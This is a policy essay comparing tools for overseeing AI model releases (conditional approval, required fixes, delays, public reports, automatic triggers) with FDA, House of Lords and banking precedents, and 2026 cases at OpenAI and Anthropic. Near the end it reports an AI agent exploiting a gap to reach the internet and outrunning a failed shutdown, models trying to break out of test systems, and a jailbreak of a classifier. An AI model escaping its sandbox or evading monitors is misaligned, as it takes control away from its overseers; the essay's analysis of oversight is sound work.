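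Agencies can also compare sites. MSHA judged a mine partly against the national average for similar mines, so it could support a claim that an operator was unusually careless. An AI overseer has only a few other developers for comparison and may not see their internal records. It could still look for patterns over time, such as the same fault returning in model after model. An overseer that reviews each release separately could easily miss a pattern like the one at Scotia, where the operator corrected violations and then let them recur.

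An overseer of one company does not have to spread its inspectors across thousands of sites. A staff of 20 could follow a single developer closely, but at MSHA each of those 20 inspectors would have to cover 600 mining operations. The SSC appears to have no staff of its own, and without one, having only a single company to watch is little advantage.

Concern for bystanders is a weaker reason to leave a veto over AI releases unused than it was to leave nursing homes open. When a government closes a nursing home, frail residents have to move and some may be harmed, whereas customers can usually keep using an old AI model while an overseer delays a new one. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or businesses already rely on would be a closer parallel to ending a home's contract.

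However, overseers' personal ties to a developer can discourage them from acting. Nursing home inspectors and mine officials often failed to act even though they do not sit on the boards of the companies they inspect or need those companies to prosper. If independent officials set fines at a sixth of the legal maximum or less, overseers who are also directors of the developer, as most of the SSC's members were in late 2025, may well use their smaller tools just as timidly.

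## Conditional approvals, required fixes, delays and public reports

Nursing home regulators had a range of smaller penalties but used them weakly, so giving an overseer powers short of a veto is not enough. How useful such a power is also depends on what the overseer must know to use it, who bears the losses while a fault remains, and how easily the developer can get around it. In the summer of 2026 the US government used rough versions of several of these powers on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, and older institutions have used them for much longer.

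### Conditional approval

A conditional approval is permission to release a model, valid only while the developer meets stated conditions. If the overseer decides that a release would be acceptable within limits, it sets conditions such as which customers may use the model, which functions stay switched off, or which tests the developer must finish by a certain date. After the release, the overseer checks whether the developer is meeting the conditions, and then widens, keeps or withdraws the permission.

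Most of the work in a conditional approval is checking that the developer meets the conditions. The overseer needs staff who can write conditions precise enough to test, and regular information about who is using the model and how. The developer loses sales because it must turn some customers away, those customers have to wait, and the public bears the remaining risk.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used conditional approvals since 1992, when it introduced accelerated approval during the AIDS epidemic. Under this program, a company may sell a drug for a serious disease when early evidence, such as shrinking tumors, makes a benefit likely but does not prove it. The company must also run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

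Companies often finish these trials late. The inspector general of the US health department reported in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022) that 104 approvals still had unfinished trials. For 35 of them, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, in the worst case by nearly 12 years. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with late trials. A company has little reason to hurry when it can sell the drug in the meantime and the trial might end its sales. Patients also have less reason to join a trial when their doctors can already prescribe the drug.

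Withdrawing an approval can be slow even after a trial fails. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in 2011. Results from the confirmatory trial, available in 2019, showed no benefit. The agency proposed withdrawal in October 2020, the company asked for a hearing, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023.

The FDA has also been flexible about what counts as meeting the condition. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. The agency later gave 29 of them regular approval, but confirmatory trials showed that patients lived longer or better for only 20.

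In December 2022 Congress tightened the system. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, companies must report progress about every six months, and a shorter procedure replaces the old hearing. The agency first used that procedure on Pepaxto, a cancer drug, and took about seven months from proposal to final decision, compared with two and a half years for Makena. Pepaxto was an easy case, though, because its maker had already stopped selling it in the United States.

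The most useful of these changes for an AI overseer is probably the requirement to start the trial before approval. A developer that wants to release a model will work quickly on anything that is delaying the release. Once the model is on sale, the developer can treat an unfinished safety test as a low priority, and the overseer has to take a product away from customers to enforce the condition.

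#### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios the model had "Mythos-like" capability, a reference to the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed officials. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

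The preview began on June 26 with about 20 partners, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the government had approved each by name. Altman had told staff in a memo that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Sharing a list is a much weaker condition than letting officials choose who is on it, but the memo suggests that officials did choose.

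The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, which was 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

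OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best path to a wide release within weeks. The Commerce Department had just forced two Anthropic models off the market, and Techopedia reported that Lutnick called Altman to warn against a public release without prior approval. The arrangement therefore worked much like a conditional approval, although neither side had a legal duty to follow it.

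Its timing was better than that of most accelerated drug approvals because OpenAI could not sell the model widely until the testing was over, and so had a strong reason to answer questions quickly. But the conditions were much vaguer, and outsiders cannot judge whether a developer has met unpublished conditions. SiliconANGLE noted at the time that it was unclear what the vetting of customers involved or how long it would last.

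Secret conditions are also easy to abuse. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the hypothetical example of a government that gives the Republican National Committee access to a new model before an election but denies it to the Democratic National Committee. An all-or-nothing power would not allow this kind of favoritism among customers. Published criteria are therefore more important when an overseer can choose who gets a model than when it can only approve or refuse the model.

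#### Reading a condition narrowly

A developer can evade a condition by disputing what it means. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, which turns their promises into legal conditions. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the rating called for special safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

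OpenAI denied breaking the law and called its framework's wording ambiguous (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company believed the model lacked this ability but admitted it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

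OpenAI may have been right, but it had written the condition, interpreted it and tested whether the model fell under it. An overseer could let the developer draft the conditions, since the developer knows the model best, but should interpret them and do some of the testing itself.

### Required fixes

An overseer that orders a fix has to say what is wrong, how the developer can show it has corrected the fault, and by when. The developer makes the change, and the overseer tests the model again. If the fault remains, the overseer needs a harsher measure to threaten. Ordering a fix takes more technical knowledge than conditional approvals, delays or public reports because the overseer has to understand the fault.

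The return of Anthropic's Fable 5 is the better documented of two recent examples. Before the Commerce Department restricted the model in June, Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safety limits. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, arguing, according to Techopedia, that researchers could get the same behavior from other companies' models and that the work in question was routine security research. The company still retrained a classifier, a program that detects and blocks dangerous exchanges. CAISI verified that the new version stopped the technique in more than 99% of attempts, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

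That sequence included a named defect, a correction and a test by someone outside the company, but it is less clear how much it improved safety. If an attacker can try 100 times and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. A 99% block rate is therefore reassuring only if the developer also notices and stops people who keep trying. An attacker might also change the technique slightly to get past the correction. A developer that wants to comply with little effort can train its model against the exact examples in the overseer's report without fixing the underlying weakness, so the overseer should keep some test cases private.

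The government also used its drastic power before it ordered the milder remedy. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that officials and companies had not agreed on how severe a jailbreak had to be to raise an alarm. A source familiar with the dispute thought a shared severity scale might have prevented the restrictions. Without such a scale, an overseer cannot easily match its response to the fault, even if it has a full range of responses.

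#### The "many changes" to GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 is much harder to assess. On the day of the general release, Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the government. Smillie (2026) points out in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that he gave no details. The talks involved the commerce and treasury secretaries and the national cyber director, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, and OpenAI called the talks a "collaborative back and forth".

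OpenAI issued a system card, a developer's report on a model's safety tests, when the GPT-5.6 preview began and another at the general release. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) lists five main points for readers, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists six. The added point describes "a more conservative approach", in which the flagship model's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models.

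The stricter blocking may have been one of the changes officials asked for. But the comparison is with earlier models, not the preview, so OpenAI may have had the same safeguards in June and only decided to mention them in July. The passage presents the approach as OpenAI's usual practice of starting cautiously and does not mention the government. Altman also had a reason to describe the talks as productive, since he wanted officials to trust the company with its next release. "Many changes" could mean anything from a retrained model to edited documents.

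An overseer could settle such doubts by publishing a short list of the defects it found and the fixes it checked. It could leave out technical details that would help an attacker. The list would also have helped CAISI defend itself against the charge that it had achieved nothing.

The developer pays for the engineering behind the stricter safeguards, but users are also burdened when a safeguard blocks harmless requests. OpenAI acknowledged this and let users retry blocked requests on less capable models. An overseer that hears only about misuse will tend to ask for more blocking than is worthwhile, so it also needs to know how many legitimate requests each safeguard stops.

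#### Testers without authority

Few overseers have the staff to do this well. CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million, but the Institute for Progress, a research group, estimated that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the president's AI plan. Kevin Frazier told Axios that the government had failed to recruit and keep technical experts, and that less than 1% of people with doctorates in AI go into government.

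Altman has asked Congress to pay for more testing at the Commerce Department and to reject any requirement for federal approval before a release. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* described this as a request for capacity to evaluate models rather than authority to block them. More testers would help, but if they cannot require anything, they depend on the developer's goodwill or its fear of some other part of the government. Developers had that fear in the summer of 2026 because the restrictions on Anthropic had shown what might happen to them. In a calmer period, a testing center might find the same defect and get no response.

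### Delay

Delay is the easiest tool to impose. When the overseer objects, the release waits until a set period ends or the overseer is satisfied. Imposing a delay takes no staff, but using it well requires people to run the missing tests or check the developer's answers. Otherwise, the developer releases the same flawed model a few weeks later.

The best-known power of this kind belongs to the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament. It once had a full veto over legislation, which it used against the government's budget in 1909. After two general elections, the Parliament Act 1911 removed that veto. The Lords kept a suspensive veto over most bills, which let them delay a bill for about two years. An act of 1949 cut this to about one year. They can delay a bill about taxes or spending for only a month.

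A government that will not compromise must pass its bill through the elected House of Commons again in the next session, after which the bill can become law without the Lords' consent. Only seven acts became law this way between 1914 and 2004, the last of them a ban on hunting with dogs, because ministers usually prefer to accept some changes and keep their timetable. The threat of delay is greatest late in a parliament, when waiting a year may push the bill past an election that the government could lose.

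The Lords also kept their full veto over bills that would extend a parliament beyond its maximum term. An AI overseer could similarly have the power to delay ordinary releases, plus a veto reserved for models that could cause a catastrophe. Developers might accept this more readily than a general veto, and the overseer would have a milder option for most disputes.

#### The executive order of June 2026

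The US government set out its own version of a waiting period just before the GPT-5.6 preview. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this based on classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

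Some press accounts described this as 30 days before a public release. Under the text, the period comes before the partners get the model, so the public might wait longer. The period is also a maximum, so a developer could offer five days.

The length was heavily negotiated. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted to cut that to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump put off signing the stricter version after industry figures objected, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI.

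The order sets up a voluntary framework and states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. According to Just Security, the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The order therefore formally gives the government early access to a model but no power to delay its release.

The Center for American Progress argues that the framework is "voluntary in name only". Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models using export controls, which rest on separate legislation. Any company asked to cooperate could infer that refusing might bring similar restrictions. The theory of anticipated reactions predicts that companies will comply to avoid such a response, and OpenAI's acceptance of a preview it disliked fits that prediction. But one case cannot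 show how long the effect lasts, and it may weaken if a later company refuses and nothing happens to it.

The administration finalized the framework in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that it was still unpublished, as did *The Many Open Questions* on October 13 (Conner, 2026), by the same author as the Center for American Progress article. *The Many Open Questions* lists which models the framework covers and who may read it among the unanswered questions. Altman has said he welcomes government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", but it is hard to see how a secret process can be understandable or fair to anyone outside it.

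Conner's proposal in the earlier article comes close to writing a suspensive veto into law. Congress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but the government would have to disclose the restriction, the company could go to court, and Congress might be able to overrule the restriction. These checks would add work for officials, who would presumably use the power less often but would have a clear legal basis when they did.

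#### Why delay costs more in a race

A developer whose release is delayed loses some weeks of sales, and may also lose its lead if rivals are close. Suppose customers will sign contracts worth 100 with whichever company releases a new kind of model first. If no rival is near, a four-week delay doesn't put those contracts at risk. If a rival is equally likely to release in any of the next 20 weeks, the delay creates a 20% chance of losing them, an expected loss of 20. If the rival is equally likely to release in any of the next five weeks, the chance rises to 80% and the expected loss to 80.

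This is part of what Sacks meant when he warned that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Axios also noted that American developers compete with increasingly capable open-source models from China. OpenAI also objected that restricted access keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. If so, a delay can leave some systems less safe, although OpenAI also had a commercial interest in making this argument because it was losing sales.

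A developer avoids most of the competitive harm of a delay if its rivals have to wait too. In the example, if both companies face a four-week review, the developer still comes first and loses only four weeks of sales. A national government can impose such a rule on every developer in its territory, but not on foreign competitors. OpenAI's SSC can delay only OpenAI, so each week of delay harms the company more. This favors having governments impose delays and company committees concentrate on fixes and conditions, which shorten a developer's lead less.

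A developer can evade a delay by submitting an unfinished model for review, continuing to train it during the 30 days, and then releasing a version that the overseer never tested. An overseer can address this by tying the period to a particular version and restarting it after any substantial change. The developer could also use the model inside the company during the wait, which matters if the danger comes from the model's own behavior. Preventing that requires authority over internal use, which few release rules provide.

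### Public reports

An overseer can also publish what it found, what it asked for and what the developer did. The report can't stop anything by itself, but customers, employees, journalists and officials who read it may put pressure on the developer. To do this, an overseer needs access to the facts and the right to publish without the developer's approval, but not many staff.

Public reports can damage the developer's reputation. They may also leave the overseer less informed, because employees and managers tend to say less to someone who might publish it. Ayres and Braithwaite's friendly inspectors learned about hazards in private conversations, and a safety committee that published everything could lose that source. It would be safer to publish decisions and reasons and to keep names and conversations confidential.

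#### Meta's duty to answer

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created its Oversight Board to review decisions about what people may post, and pays for it through a trust. The board's rulings on particular posts bind the company. Meta can reject the board's recommendations about wider policy, but it must respond to them publicly, normally within 60 days.

Facebook, for example, suspended Donald Trump's accounts indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. That May the board upheld the suspension but objected to its indefinite length, which did not match any penalty in Facebook's rules. It gave the company six months to choose a proportionate penalty and made 19 policy recommendations. A month later Facebook announced a two-year suspension and responded to the recommendations, accepting 15 in full and one in part, declining to act on one, and leaving two under consideration.

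Facebook had been less open about a program called cross-check, which gave posts by prominent users extra review before the company removed them. The board complained in October 2021 that Facebook had not mentioned the program when it first referred the Trump case, although it was plainly relevant. The company then asked for advice on cross-check, and the board made 32 recommendations in December 2022. Meta agreed to adopt 11 fully and 15 partly, though a company can sound cooperative by partly adopting a recommendation while changing very little.

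A duty to answer also applies only when someone asks a question. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticized the company for making the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. Content decisions also have much lower stakes than most decisions about AI models. Meta loses almost nothing by restoring a post, so its record of compliance is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a request to hold back its main product.

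Some overseers make their objections public by leaving. Axon, which makes Taser weapons, had an outside ethics advisory board. Nine of its 11 members resigned in June 2022 after the company, without first consulting them, announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools. Axon paused the project, but the resignations effectively ended the board. Resignation is an all-or-nothing way to object publicly, while a regular public report would let advisers object and keep their positions.

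#### What OpenAI could report

OpenAI's promised annual report on its mission could fill in the details missing from Kolter's testimony about the SSC's two formal requests for delay. The report would help even more if it stated how many releases the SSC reviewed and how many requests management refused, because readers could compare those numbers from year to year.

Much of this would be harmless to publish after the model's release. A company that reported only that its committee "engaged regularly with management" would satisfy a promise to report but tell readers nothing. The committee could prevent this by writing its own section of the report, as the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do in Anthropic's report. A duty like Meta's would go further and require management to reply to each recommendation.

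#### State disclosure and audit laws

Several American states have passed laws requiring some reporting. California's SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about whether a company is following its published framework, and violations can bring large fines. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. An Illinois law goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors can look at records that a company would never publish, so they should be harder to satisfy with vague language, though much will depend on who chooses and pays them.

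According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord has the same weakness as the June order, since a company can stop complying when compliance becomes expensive.

### A complete set of powers in European law

The European Union's AI Act combines most of these tools. It covers general-purpose AI models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT, and sets stricter requirements for those that could cause harm across the EU. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Its powers closely resemble the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

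| Power | What the Commission may do |
|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and other information from the developer |
| Evaluation | Test the model or appoint independent experts to do it, with access to the source code if necessary |
| Required measures | Call on the developer to meet its legal duties, or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Limit the model's availability in the EU or take it off the market |
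| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission normally starts with an informal dialogue. It may evaluate a model if the documents do not show whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, for instance after a warning from its panel of scientists. During talks on corrective measures, a developer can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The developer and the Commission have then agreed on a required fix. At least the officials involved know what it is, which avoids the uncertainty over what OpenAI changed in GPT-5.6.

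Fines support every other power, because a company risks one if it withholds information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a required measure. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. The threat of a fine gives developers a reason to obey small orders that they could otherwise defy without consequence. Fines also let officials punish defiance severely without cutting off customers' access to the model.

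The largest gap is before release. A developer does not need the Commission's approval to put a model on the market, and most of these powers apply to models that are already there. The developer can therefore earn money while the requests and evaluations proceed. This process may be too slow for a fault that causes damage in days, even if every official is willing to act.

The Act's duties on developers of these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Developers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short to judge how firmly it will use them.

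### One release under four tools

The tools fail in different ways, mainly because they place the cost of an uncorrected fault on different people.

| Tool | What the overseer must know | Who pays while the fault remains | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional approval | Whether the developer is keeping to the limits | The developer and excluded customers, with some risk to the public | Reading the conditions narrowly; finishing tests late |
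| Required fix after release | What the defect is and how to test the correction | The public | Correcting the reported examples but not the weakness |
| Delay | That there is reason for doubt | The developer and all waiting customers | Submitting an early version; waiting out the clock |
| Public report | What the developer did and why | The public, and the developer's reputation | Vague language; leaving out what nobody asks about |

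Suppose a new model gives somewhat too much help with one kind of cyberattack. It will be on sale for 20 weeks before a successor replaces it. Each week of general sale brings a benefit of 4 to the company and its customers and an expected harm of 2 to everyone else. The developer needs three weeks to fix the defect. A limited release to vetted customers would keep 30% of the benefit and only 10% of the harm.

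| Response | Expected harm | Benefit lost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve and do nothing | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Block the model for good | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Limited release until the developer corrects the defect | 0.6 | 8.4 | 9 |
| General release, with a fix due in three weeks | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Three-week delay, during which the developer corrects the defect | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Three-week delay, after which the defect remains | 34 | 12 | 46 |
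| Public report, with an even chance that the developer responds within three weeks | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An overseer that could only approve or block the model would approve it with the defect. Every smaller tool leads to a better outcome, except that a delay is worse than doing nothing if nobody uses it to correct the defect. The public report helps less than an order would, because it lets the developer decide whether to fix the defect.

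The required fix has the lowest total here because the defect is moderate. If the expected harm were between about 3.1 and 12 a week, the limited release would have the lowest total. Above 12 a week, it would be better to let nobody use the model until the developer had corrected the defect. An overseer with several tools therefore still has to estimate the harm, at least roughly, to choose among them.

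The ranking also assumes that the developer finishes on time. If the correction takes ten weeks instead of three, the general release causes harm of 20, all of it to the public, and the developer loses nothing by being slow. The limited release causes harm of 2, but the developer and its customers give up benefits of 28. That total of 30 is higher, but it gives the developer a strong reason to finish sooner. A cautious overseer might allow the general release on condition that access narrows to vetted customers if the developer misses the three-week deadline.

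## Automatic triggers instead of discretion

An automatic trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that a stated event brings a stated consequence. A small example is a permission that narrows automatically when a developer misses a deadline. When the event happens, nobody has to decide whether the fault is bad enough to act on, or face executives who think it isn't. Such rules are the main alternative to giving overseers more tools. American nursing home regulators were almost as reluctant to use mild penalties as drastic ones, so overseers may need less discretion.

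### Why giving up a choice can help

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated the advantage of rules in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) with a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build houses there, so it says it will not pay for flood defenses. But everyone knows that once the houses exist, it will be sensible to protect them, so people build and the government puts up the dams. A law against building there would have worked better, because the government would not have had to decide later whether to protect the houses.

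An overseer that is reluctant to use a veto has the same problem. In the earlier take-it-or-leave-it example, the overseer wanted a risk of 2 and would lose 6 points by blocking a model, so it had to accept a risk of 8. If a rule automatically blocked anything above 3, the threat would be credible because the overseer would not have to decide whether to carry it out. The developer would then propose 3, and the overseer would lose 1 point instead of 6.

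An automatic rule works only if it measures risk well. Suppose the developer still wants a risk of 10 and gains nothing from a blocked model, but the test that triggers the rule misses 40% of violations. The developer then does better by proposing 10, since a 40% chance of 10 is worth more to it than a certain 3. The overseer's average loss is 6.8, which is worse than with no rule if the overseer could have seen the true risk itself. In this example, the rule backfires whenever the test misses more than 30% of violations. False alarms do less damage here. If the test wrongly blocked one acceptable model in ten, the overseer's average loss would be only 1.5.

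Under an automatic rule, the developer can no longer ask the overseer for leniency, but it can argue that the event never happened or that the rule doesn't cover it. If that fails, it can try to get the rule changed. A company can quickly rewrite its own policy, but a contract with an independent overseer is harder to change, and a statute is harder still.

### Prompt corrective action in American banking

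American savings and loan associations took deposits and made mortgages. During the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent ones stay open, hoping they would recover. Some took bigger gambles, because their owners had little left to lose and the government insured their depositors. The crisis cost taxpayers about $124 billion. The economists George Benston and George Kaufman had proposed that regulators be required to step in by stages as a bank weakened. Congress adopted a version of the idea in December 1991 and called it prompt corrective action.

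The trigger is a bank's capital, roughly the value of what it owns minus what it owes. Capital absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. The law created five capital categories. This table gives the original limits for one measure, total capital as a share of assets weighted by risk. A bank must also pass other capital tests, and regulators have since added more.

| Category | Capital ratio | What must happen |
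|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% to 10% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | The bank must file a plan to restore its capital, limit its growth and get approval for new branches and acquisitions |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | The regulator must also impose at least one measure from a list, such as a sale of new shares, a merger or new management; executives get no raises or bonuses without approval |
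| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | The regulator must put the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, unless it documents that another course would be better |

This is an enforcement pyramid with much of the discretion removed. The bank's condition decides the level, and bankers don't get extra time for being cooperative. Regulators keep some choice within each level. They can also move a bank down a category for unsafe practices and extend the final deadline.

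#### The record in 2008

The financial crisis was the first severe test of prompt corrective action. GAO concluded in 2011 that the process had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. Every bank that went through the process because it was short of capital and then failed caused the fund a loss. These losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as those from failed banks that had never gone through the process.

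If regulators close a bank while it still has capital equal to 2% of its assets, the insurer should lose little or nothing. The insurer's actual losses suggest that much of the reported capital did not exist. Suppose a bank reports assets of $1 billion and capital of $20 million, but its property loans are worth $100 million less than the value in its accounts. When it reaches the 2% limit, its debts already exceed its assets by $80 million. Banks are often slow to admit such losses, and capital is among the last figures to fall when a bank is in trouble.

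Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, still counted as well capitalized when regulators seized it in September 2008. Depositors had withdrawn more than $16 billion in under two weeks, but this did not trigger the capital rule because the capital ratio did not measure withdrawals. The rule failed the same way in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed while well capitalized.

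IndyMac, a California mortgage lender, shows how officials can keep a trigger from operating by changing the number that sets it off. In May 2008 its parent company paid in $18 million of new capital. A senior official at its regulator let the bank count the money as if it had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac in the top category and free to take brokered deposits without permission, and it was quieter than waiving the restriction would have been. The bank failed that July and cost the insurance fund more than $10 billion.

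The 1991 law also required regulators to write binding standards on matters other than capital, such as asset quality and executive pay. In 1994, before anyone had much experience with those standards, Congress let regulators issue guidelines instead and decide for themselves whether a bank that fell short had to submit a plan.

The law did not end regulators' reluctance to act, but it probably reduced it when a bank was close to failing, because closure became the normal course at that point. GAO found that supervisors had often noticed problems long before capital fell but had been inconsistent about acting on them. Regulators told GAO that the process made closures more orderly and encouraged banks to raise capital. Banks held more capital during the 1990s, but a new international standard and an economic recovery at about the same time may also have contributed.

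### OpenAI's rule for critical capabilities

Several AI developers have written triggers into their own safety policies. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, such policies share commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards for them. The British government also recommended, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, that developers set thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause.

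Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the company could continue developing a model only if it scored "high" or below with safeguards in place. A model at the next level, "critical", had to wait. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) changed the condition. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security standards the model needs. The framework also calls for enough protection during development to bring the risk down. But it left the standards to be specified later, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that April.

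For hacking, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without help, as GPT-6 Astra could, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended systems when given only a general goal. Either ability is much harder to measure than a capital ratio. OpenAI's leadership decides whether a model has reached the level on the advice of staff, as it does with releases, so the people the rule is supposed to restrain also decide when it applies.

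#### What happened in August

OpenAI concluded on August 6, 2026, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing internal work on Astra, except work that already met stricter security controls. Axios's report that the framework required the slowdown was accurate but incomplete, because the framework used the stronger word "halt".

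OpenAI could answer that it had not yet confirmed the rating, or that by writing new controls it had specified the missing standards and so met the condition for continuing. Both readings are possible because the rule leaves open how sure the company must be of the rating, where it must publish the standards, and who checks that they are good enough.

A larger pause became public on August 18. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the attack on Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety,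 and noted that the framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical level.

The framework probably did not trigger this pause. The pause began in late July, before the finding about Astra, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The attack on Hugging Face was the more likely cause, and no published rule specified what should follow such an event.

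OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It had still not updated the framework, and Not For Private Gain criticized the safeguards as "being improvised at the moment of need". The safeguards may still have been good. In an OpenAI test built from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, the previous model tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. But a company that writes the standard after seeing the model can choose one that the model will pass.

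The promise to halt may also be weaker than it looks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document to comply with California's SB 53 and the European rules. Not For Private Gain found that this document leaves out the halt at the Critical level. OpenAI risks legal penalties for violating the second document, but its most drastic commitment appears only in the first, which seems to have less legal force.

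### The pause of September 20 to October 1

One part of the August changes came closer to an automatic trigger. OpenAI expected staff to pause an activity if monitoring flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they could not establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The first known test of this policy came a month later.

On September 20, an AI agent was practicing web searches on a stored copy of the internet. It found a gap in the system that looks up web addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. The delay came from the failed shutdown, not from anyone's reluctance to use a drastic power.

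OpenAI then went much further than its procedure required. It stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to its report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026). It also said in advance that the pause would end after it had proved that the gap was closed and testers had made further attempts to break the system. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on October 1, after 11 days. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, announced during the pause, was also discretionary.

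| Step in 2026 | Did a published rule require it? |
|---|---|
| Two-week training pause from late July | Apparently not; it followed the Hugging Face attack |
| Partial pause of work on Astra, August 7 | Yes, though the rule called for a halt |
| Stronger safeguards for Astra | Yes, but the rule did not say which |
| Largest training run on hold until August 28 | Only if it would have developed a Critical model further |
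| Stopping the run that escaped on September 20 | Probably, under the 30-minute procedure, and much sooner |
| Pausing all other work on the most capable models | No |

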